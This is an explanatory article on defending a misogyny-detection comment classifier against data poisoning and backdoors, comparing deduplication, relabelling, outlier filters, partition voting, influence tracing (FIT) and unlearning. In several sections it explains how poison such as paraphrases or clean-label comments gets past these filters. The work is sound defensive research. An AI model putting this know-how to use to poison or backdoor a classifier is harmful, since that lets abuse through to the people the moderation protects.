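Software can find exact copies of a comment by ignoring capital letters, punctuation and extra spaces, then comparing short codes, called fingerprints, calculated from each text. Removing the copies should completely defeat the simplest version of Enneifer and colleagues' attack, because the original comment then counts once, as it did before the attack. This method misses paraphrases because their fingerprints are different.

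Software can find near-duplicates by dividing the number of distinct words two comments share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If an attacker replaces two words in a comment of 12 distinct words, the two versions share 10 words out of 14, a similarity of 0.71. If the attacker writes a new 12-word sentence that keeps only three of the old words, the similarity is 3 out of 21, or 0.14. With a threshold of 0.7, the software catches the first paraphrase but not the second. Lowering the threshold to 0.14 would delete many honest comments, since any two replies to the same video may share a few words.

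A language model can compare meanings instead, which should catch most full paraphrases. But if 40 viewers independently defend the presenter, their comments will also mean nearly the same thing. Limiting the combined weight of such a group is probably better than deleting it. If 30 paraphrases count as only five comments, their effect falls from 75% of the maximum to 33%, using the numbers from the earlier illustration of Granziol's formula. Any honest replies in the group also lose weight.

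Repetition can also be informative. If 500 people post the same sexist slogan, a platform has good reason to want its classifier to recognise it, and may not want to reduce the 500 comments to one. It could remove duplicates only among comments labelled harmless, but an attacker who wanted harmless comments flagged could then add many copies of them labelled "misogynistic".

### Labelling suspicious comments again

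Few platforms can afford to label every comment twice. They could start by relabelling comments that resemble known abuse but are labelled harmless, and comments whose label contradicts the previous classifier's prediction.

Having new annotators relabel comments without seeing the old labels works against wrong labels, though not perfectly. In the dataset by Guest and colleagues, an annotator had roughly a 53% chance of confirming another's "misogynistic" label. Suppose 30 misogynistic comments carry the false label "not misogynistic". If the new annotators recognise 53% of them, they correct about 16 and leave 14. The 16 corrected comments now raise the target's score, and if the model's errors on all 30 are of similar size, this roughly cancels the effect of the other 14.

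A second annotator won't object to clean-label poison, because its label is correct. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) works out mathematically how much honest labelling restricts an attacker. It studies a logistic regression that updates its weights after every new example. The attacker wants to move the model to a particular set of weights. The attacker knows all the data and can insert examples anywhere, but someone else labels them.

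What matters is whether correctly labelled examples exist that push the weights in exactly the desired direction. If there are such examples, including arbitrarily weak ones for fine adjustments, the attack succeeds quickly. The number of examples needed, *K*, is then at most about

K = C · log(λ/ε)

where λ is the size of the desired weights, ε is how close to them the attacker wants to get, and *C* is a constant. Because of the logarithm, getting twice as close takes only a fixed number of extra examples. At the other extreme, if all correctly labelled examples fit inside a convex region (one without dents or holes) that this direction never enters, no number of them can produce the desired weights.

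The impossibility result offers limited reassurance for moderation, because someone who wants to get one insult past the filter doesn't need a particular set of weights. Any weights that push the insult's score below the threshold will do. In the three-word example, two training steps on a correctly labelled reply calling an insult unfair were enough to do this.

### Filters for unusual examples

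Automatic filters remove training examples that look different from the rest. Some remove comments that are far from others with the same label, and some remove comments with a high loss.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, developed three attacks to get past such filters. With 3% poison, they raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. The filters they defeated included ones that checked an example's nearest neighbours, its loss, and whether it fitted the main patterns of variation in the data. Their poison repeats a few points many times, so the nearest neighbours of a poison example are other poison examples. Removing duplicates might therefore weaken these attacks, although an attacker could vary the copies slightly.

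Koh and colleagues also found that many older attacks fail against the same filters, so filters are worth having against attackers who don't plan for them. The team's own attacks aimed to lower the overall accuracy of linear models, so the figures don't measure how often a targeted attack on a neural network would get past the filters. But a targeted attack needs to change much less.

#### The trouble with high losses

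Training on a poison comment lowers its loss, so a filter that calculates loss with the finished model may miss it. In the three-word example, the poison comment's loss fell from 0.97 to 0.30 in two steps. It would be better to calculate the loss with the previous classifier, which was not trained on the new comments.

The filter can also remove the comments that are most useful for training a misogyny classifier. Suppose 600 of 6,000 training comments are misogynistic and the classifier misses half of them. Those 300 comments will have some of the highest losses in the dataset. A filter that deletes the 5% of comments with the highest loss removes 300 comments, so in the worst case it deletes half of the misogynistic examples. Sending high-loss comments to annotators instead of deleting them takes more time but avoids this.

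#### The slab filter

Wang and colleagues compared several filters for models that keep learning from new data. The simplest one, which only rejects examples with unusually large feature values, turned out to be weak in general. They were more optimistic about the "slab" filter, which measures how far an example lies from the average of its class along the line between the two class averages:

score = |(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)|

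Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average features of the two classes, *x* is the example and μ_y is the average for its label. If the score is above a threshold, the filter rejects the example.

Suppose "stupid", "woman" and "unfair" appear in 60%, 50% and 10% of abusive comments, and in 10%, 30% and 20% of harmless ones. The difference between the averages is (0.5, 0.2, −0.1). A comment that contains all three words and has the label "harmless" gets a score of

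|0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.8| = 0.51

while a harmless comment with only the word "woman" gets 0.11. A threshold of 0.4 would reject the poison from the three-word example. It would also reject every honest reply containing those words, and a classifier without such replies will tend to flag people who object to sexism.

Wang and colleagues found that defences work well when the two classes are clearly separate and there are few features. Misogyny detection has many features and classes that lie close together, which they found makes attacks easier. They also built their filters from clean data that the attacker couldn't alter, so a platform would need to start with a trusted set of comments.

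In 2025, You and Lowd, as well as Xue and colleagues, tested automatic defences on text. Some weakened the backdoors, but none reliably stopped poison designed to pass inspection. Filters have even fewer signs to detect when the poison consists of ordinary comments, as in the attack by Enneifer and colleagues.

### Certified defence by partition

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. The easiest to understand uses a fixed rule, such as a calculation on each comment's text, to divide the training comments into 50 separate parts. The team trains one classifier on each part, and all 50 vote on each new comment.

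An added comment ends up in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose the classifiers vote 40 to 10 that a comment is misogynistic. If an attacker adds 14 examples and each one changes a vote, the result is still 26 to 24. It takes 15 to produce a tie. The guarantee holds whatever the 14 examples contain, however wrong their labels are, and even if the attacker knows everything about the system. In general, with *a* votes for the winning label and *b* for the other, the vote is safe against any number of added examples smaller than

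(a − b) / 2

A vote of 27 to 23 is therefore safe against only one added example, and a unanimous vote of 50 to 0 against only 24. With 50 models, no vote is guaranteed to be safe against the 30 poison examples in the earlier illustration.

The guarantee depends on some details:

- The rule must assign each comment without looking at the others. Otherwise one new comment could move many old ones to different parts.
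- Each model must use a fixed random seed, so that a part without poison always produces the same model.
- An attacker who can alter existing comments is more dangerous than one who can only add them. An altered comment may leave one part and enter another, which affects two models, so a vote of 40 to 10 is safe against only seven alterations.
- All 50 models may start from the same pretrained language model. If someone has poisoned that model, the guarantee doesn't help.

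Exact copies are particularly ineffective here. They all have the same fingerprint, so a thousand copies go to the same part and can change only one vote. Paraphrases spread over many parts. (An ordinary group of models that all train on the full data offers no such guarantee, because every model sees all the poison.)

#### What the guarantee costs

Dividing 6,000 comments among 50 models gives each model 120, of which about 12 are misogynistic if the overall rate is 10%. The BERT model in the study by Guest and colleagues was trained on about 410 misogynistic examples and still missed half of the misogyny in its test set. A model trained on 12 will not have seen most of the insults it is supposed to recognise.

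The vote may then be 40 to 10 in favour of "not misogynistic" for a comment that is plainly abusive. The guarantee applies even to this mistake, because it ensures only that poison can't change the result, not that the result is correct. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, note that certified defences have in some cases caused up to ten times as many errors on clean data. Neural networks can learn a rare case, such as new slang, from one or two examples, but these defences prevent that by limiting the influence of any single example.

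Splitting the data into fewer parts gives better models but weaker guarantees. With ten models, each gets 600 comments, 60 of them misogynistic, but a vote of 8 to 2 is safe against only two added examples. The choice is easier for a large platform with 600,000 comments, which could train 50 models with 1,200 misogynistic examples each, or 500 models with 120 each. With 500 models, a vote of 400 to 100 would be safe against 149 added examples. Total training hardly changes, because each model trains only on its own part, but every new comment needs 500 scores instead of one.

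A compromise would be to keep an ordinary classifier for most decisions and send a comment to a human moderator whenever the voting models flag it but the ordinary classifier doesn't. An attacker with 14 examples then couldn't prevent a comment with a 40-to-10 vote from being flagged or reviewed. Moderators would have more comments to review, however, because 50 weak models would also flag many harmless ones.

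### Checking a new version before and after release

Before a new classifier goes live, the team can test it on a fixed set of comments that are known to be abusive or harmless and are never used for training. This test reveals crude poisoning but rarely a targeted attack.

Adding abusive comments with a blank for a name makes the same test set more useful for finding backdoors and attacks on groups. Suppose there are 200 of these comments, and the classifier normally catches 80% of them, with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. If it catches only 40% with a particular politician's name in the blank, something is wrong. Testing 300 well-known names takes 60,000 classifications, which is little work for a small model. This test can't find a secret code word, and the team must keep the comments and names confidential, since an attacker who knew the names could choose a different one.

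The team can also run the old and new versions on the same recent comments and read those that only the old version flags. Many of the differences will be random, like those Gomez and colleagues found when they changed only the random seed. Training the new version three times and reading only the comments that all three allow should remove much of this noise. Changes that cluster around one person or phrase deserve the closest look.

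A target comment that nobody has posted yet can't appear in either test, so it makes sense to keep the old version running for a while after the new one takes over, and to send a moderator any comment that the old version flags but the new one allows. If the poison entered the data only in the latest round, the old version will still flag the target. But if the versions disagree in this way on 1% of 100,000 daily comments, moderators have 1,000 extra comments to read every day. An attacker could also wait to post the target comment until the platform switches off the old version.

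Once users report an abusive comment, a moderator can remove it and add its fingerprint to a list of blocked texts. Hammoudeh and Lowd mention such a lookup table as a simple remedy that requires no changes to the training data. It suits targeted attacks well but is useless against backdoors. In a targeted attack, the poison may no longer work if the attacker rewords the text to get around the list.

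### Tracing a missed comment back to its poison

A reported comment that the classifier should have caught may also help to locate the poisoned training examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd start from the observation that a few poisoned examples can change a prediction only if each has an unusually large influence on it. The prediction for the attacker's target therefore depends heavily on a small group of training examples, whereas most predictions depend a little on many.

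Existing influence scores often fail to find this group for the same reason that loss filters are unreliable. Poison examples reinforce each other, so the model learns them quickly and their losses and gradients become small. Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated this by adding 150 images of a handwritten zero, labelled "airplane", to 10,000 images of frogs and airplanes. Those 150 images caused the trained model to classify every new zero as an airplane, yet no standard method, including TracIn, consistently ranked them among the five most influential images.

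Their solution is to divide each gradient by its length so that only its direction counts. Applied to the checkpoint version of TracIn, this gives a score called GAS (gradient aggregated similarity):

GAS(z, z′) = η₁ cos(g₁, g₁′) + … + η_k cos(g_k, g_k′)

Here *g* is the gradient of the training example *z* at each checkpoint, *g′* is that of the suspected target *z′*, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The defender doesn't know the correct label for every comment, so GAS uses the label that the finished model predicts, which gives poison a high positive score.

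In the three-word example, the poison comment's gradient has the direction (1, 1, 1) and the target's has (1, 1, 0), so the cosine between them is 2/√6, or 0.82. It stays at 0.82 while the model's error on the poison comment falls from 0.62 to 0.26, whereas an ordinary TracIn score would shrink with that error.

#### From scores to a cleaned dataset

The full method, FIT, calculates these scores between each suspicious comment and all training examples. It then measures how far each score lies from the median, using a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't distort. If several training examples have exceptionally high scores, the comment is probably a target. FIT removes those examples, retrains the model and repeats the process until the prediction changes.

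To test FIT on text, Hammoudeh and Lowd used Wallace and colleagues' attack on film reviews, which succeeded 97.9% of the time before the defence. FIT removed 99.6% of the poison and only 0.02% of the clean data, or about 13 examples, and accuracy on other texts rose by 0.2 percentage points. The attack's success rate on the analysed targets fell to zero, but this was guaranteed because FIT keeps removing data until the target's prediction changes. The small number of clean examples removed is therefore much better evidence that FIT works.

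Knowing one target of a backdoor attack can be enough to defend against the attack on all its targets. In an experiment with spoken digits, cleaning the data for a single target reduced the attack's success rate on all targets from 100% to 4.7%. With an image backdoor, the success rate fell from 90.5% to 11.9%.

#### An attacker who knows the defence

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested an attacker who tries to avoid detection. They used an attack on images, whose pixels can be adjusted more freely than words. The attacker changed the poison images to fool the model while keeping their GAS scores low. The defence got only slightly worse. The true target's average suspicion rank went from 1.16 to 1.28, where 1 is the most suspicious.

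The cleaning was less thorough, however. In one of four combinations of image categories, FIT stopped once the target's prediction changed, after removing only 17.5% of the poison. The rest stayed in the dataset, where it could still affect similar images or future training runs.

According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the method can also fail if there are very few poison examples, if poison makes up a large share of the data (such as 10%), or if the poison is no more influential than clean data. The last case matters most for the attack by Enneifer and colleagues, because its poison copies the influence of real comments. A group of 30 paraphrases with the same strong influence should still stand out, but this is a guess, because the experiment with film reviews used artificial poison with wrong labels.

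A moderation team would have to decide which comments to examine, most obviously reported comments that the classifier missed. Most of these will be ordinary mistakes rather than an attacker's targets. If FIT runs on an ordinary mistake, it may delete honest training comments until the prediction changes, and an attacker could provoke this deliberately. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest limiting how much FIT may remove before a person reviews the case. FIT also takes a lot of computation, since it needs a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint. To save time, the team can roughly rank all suspicious comments using one checkpoint and analyse only the top tenth in full.

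### Rollback, retraining and unlearning

When a team discovers poisoning, the fastest response is to go back to an earlier version of the classifier. This works only if that version predates the poison, so the team needs to keep several old versions and test them on the content the attack is known to target. Going back also loses everything the classifier has learned since, including new slang.

The lasting solution is to delete the poison and retrain. Fine-tuning a small classifier again is usually affordable, but finding all the poison is harder. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which 1% of the training data had been manipulated. Even when the researchers knew 80% of the manipulated examples and retrained without them, the harmful effects remained. In a dataset of 6,000 comments, the classifier would still be poisoned after 48 of the 60 poison examples had been found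 and removed. Records of who wrote and labelled each comment are most useful here, because they can link the 48 known examples to the other 12.

#### Can a model forget its poison?

Retraining a large language model takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the effect of particular training examples from a finished model with much less. Some methods continue training on the remaining clean data, others reverse the training steps for the unwanted examples, and others weaken the weights that depend on them most.

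*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. The researchers gave each method the exact set of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. One test used GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews, of which 375 (1.5%) were poisoned with a backdoor. None of the methods they tried on this model worked as well as retraining it without the poisoned reviews.

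After poisoned images had lowered a model's overall accuracy to 69.6%, further training on clean data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining, but this method usually failed against targeted poison. Reversing the training steps helped against targeted poison in an image model but not in GPT-2. Adding random noise during unlearning reduced GPT-2's accuracy by 10%.

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations, which they tested on simple linear models. Poison moves a model's weights further than the same amount of clean data does, so undoing its effect takes more steps. Poison also moves the weights in directions that clean data doesn't affect. In the earlier backdoor example, further training on clean comments doesn't change the trigger word's weight, because those comments don't contain the word.

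Other results, from image models, are less discouraging. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that a method called SSD could remove one simple backdoor when the defender knew only 10% of the poison. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved on SSD for defenders who know only part of the poison, and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But SSD also failed in the image tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, who used different attacks. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, found that their success varies considerably with the type of poisoning and the setting. A team that has found all the poison in a small classifier's data can simply retrain, so it has little reason to risk unlearning.

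### Comparing the defences

The table lists the defences in the order a team could use them. "Reasoning" means the claim follows from how the attack works, without an experiment on poisoned comments to support it.

| Defence | What it can stop | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of text, author and labeller | Edits after approval; also helps find remaining poison | Reasoning | Privacy |
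| Account limits | Many examples from one person | Reasoning | Less data from active users |
| Removing exact duplicates | Copies of existing comments | Reasoning | Loses information about common phrases |
| Limiting near-duplicates | Light paraphrases, or full ones if software compares meaning | Reasoning | Honest comments that make the same point lose weight |
| Second labelling | Wrong labels, but not clean-label poison | Proofs for logistic regression by Wang and colleagues | Annotators' time |
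| Outlier and loss filters | Attacks that don't plan for them | Koh and colleagues got past them and raised spam errors from 3% to 24% | Can delete rare slang and abusive examples |
| Partition into 50 models | Any 14 added examples, if the vote is 40 to 10 | Mathematical guarantee | 12 misogynistic examples per model in a set of 6,000; 50 scores per comment |
| Fixed test comments with many names | Backdoors and group attacks tied to known names | Reasoning | Keeping the test secret and up to date |
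| Running the old version alongside the new one | Targeted attacks soon after retraining | Reasoning | Extra comments for moderators to read |
| List of blocked texts | Repeated posting of a known target | Reasoning | Someone has to report the comment first |
| Tracing influence with FIT | Targeted attacks and backdoors, once a target is known | Hammoudeh and Lowd removed 99.6% of the poison from film reviews | Computation; may delete honest comments |
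| Retraining without the poison | Any attack, if the team finds nearly all the poison | Knowing 80% was not enough in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* | A thorough search |
| Machine unlearning | Some attacks on overall accuracy, rarely targeted ones | Eight methods fell short of retraining in tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues | Poison may remain, and accuracy may fall |
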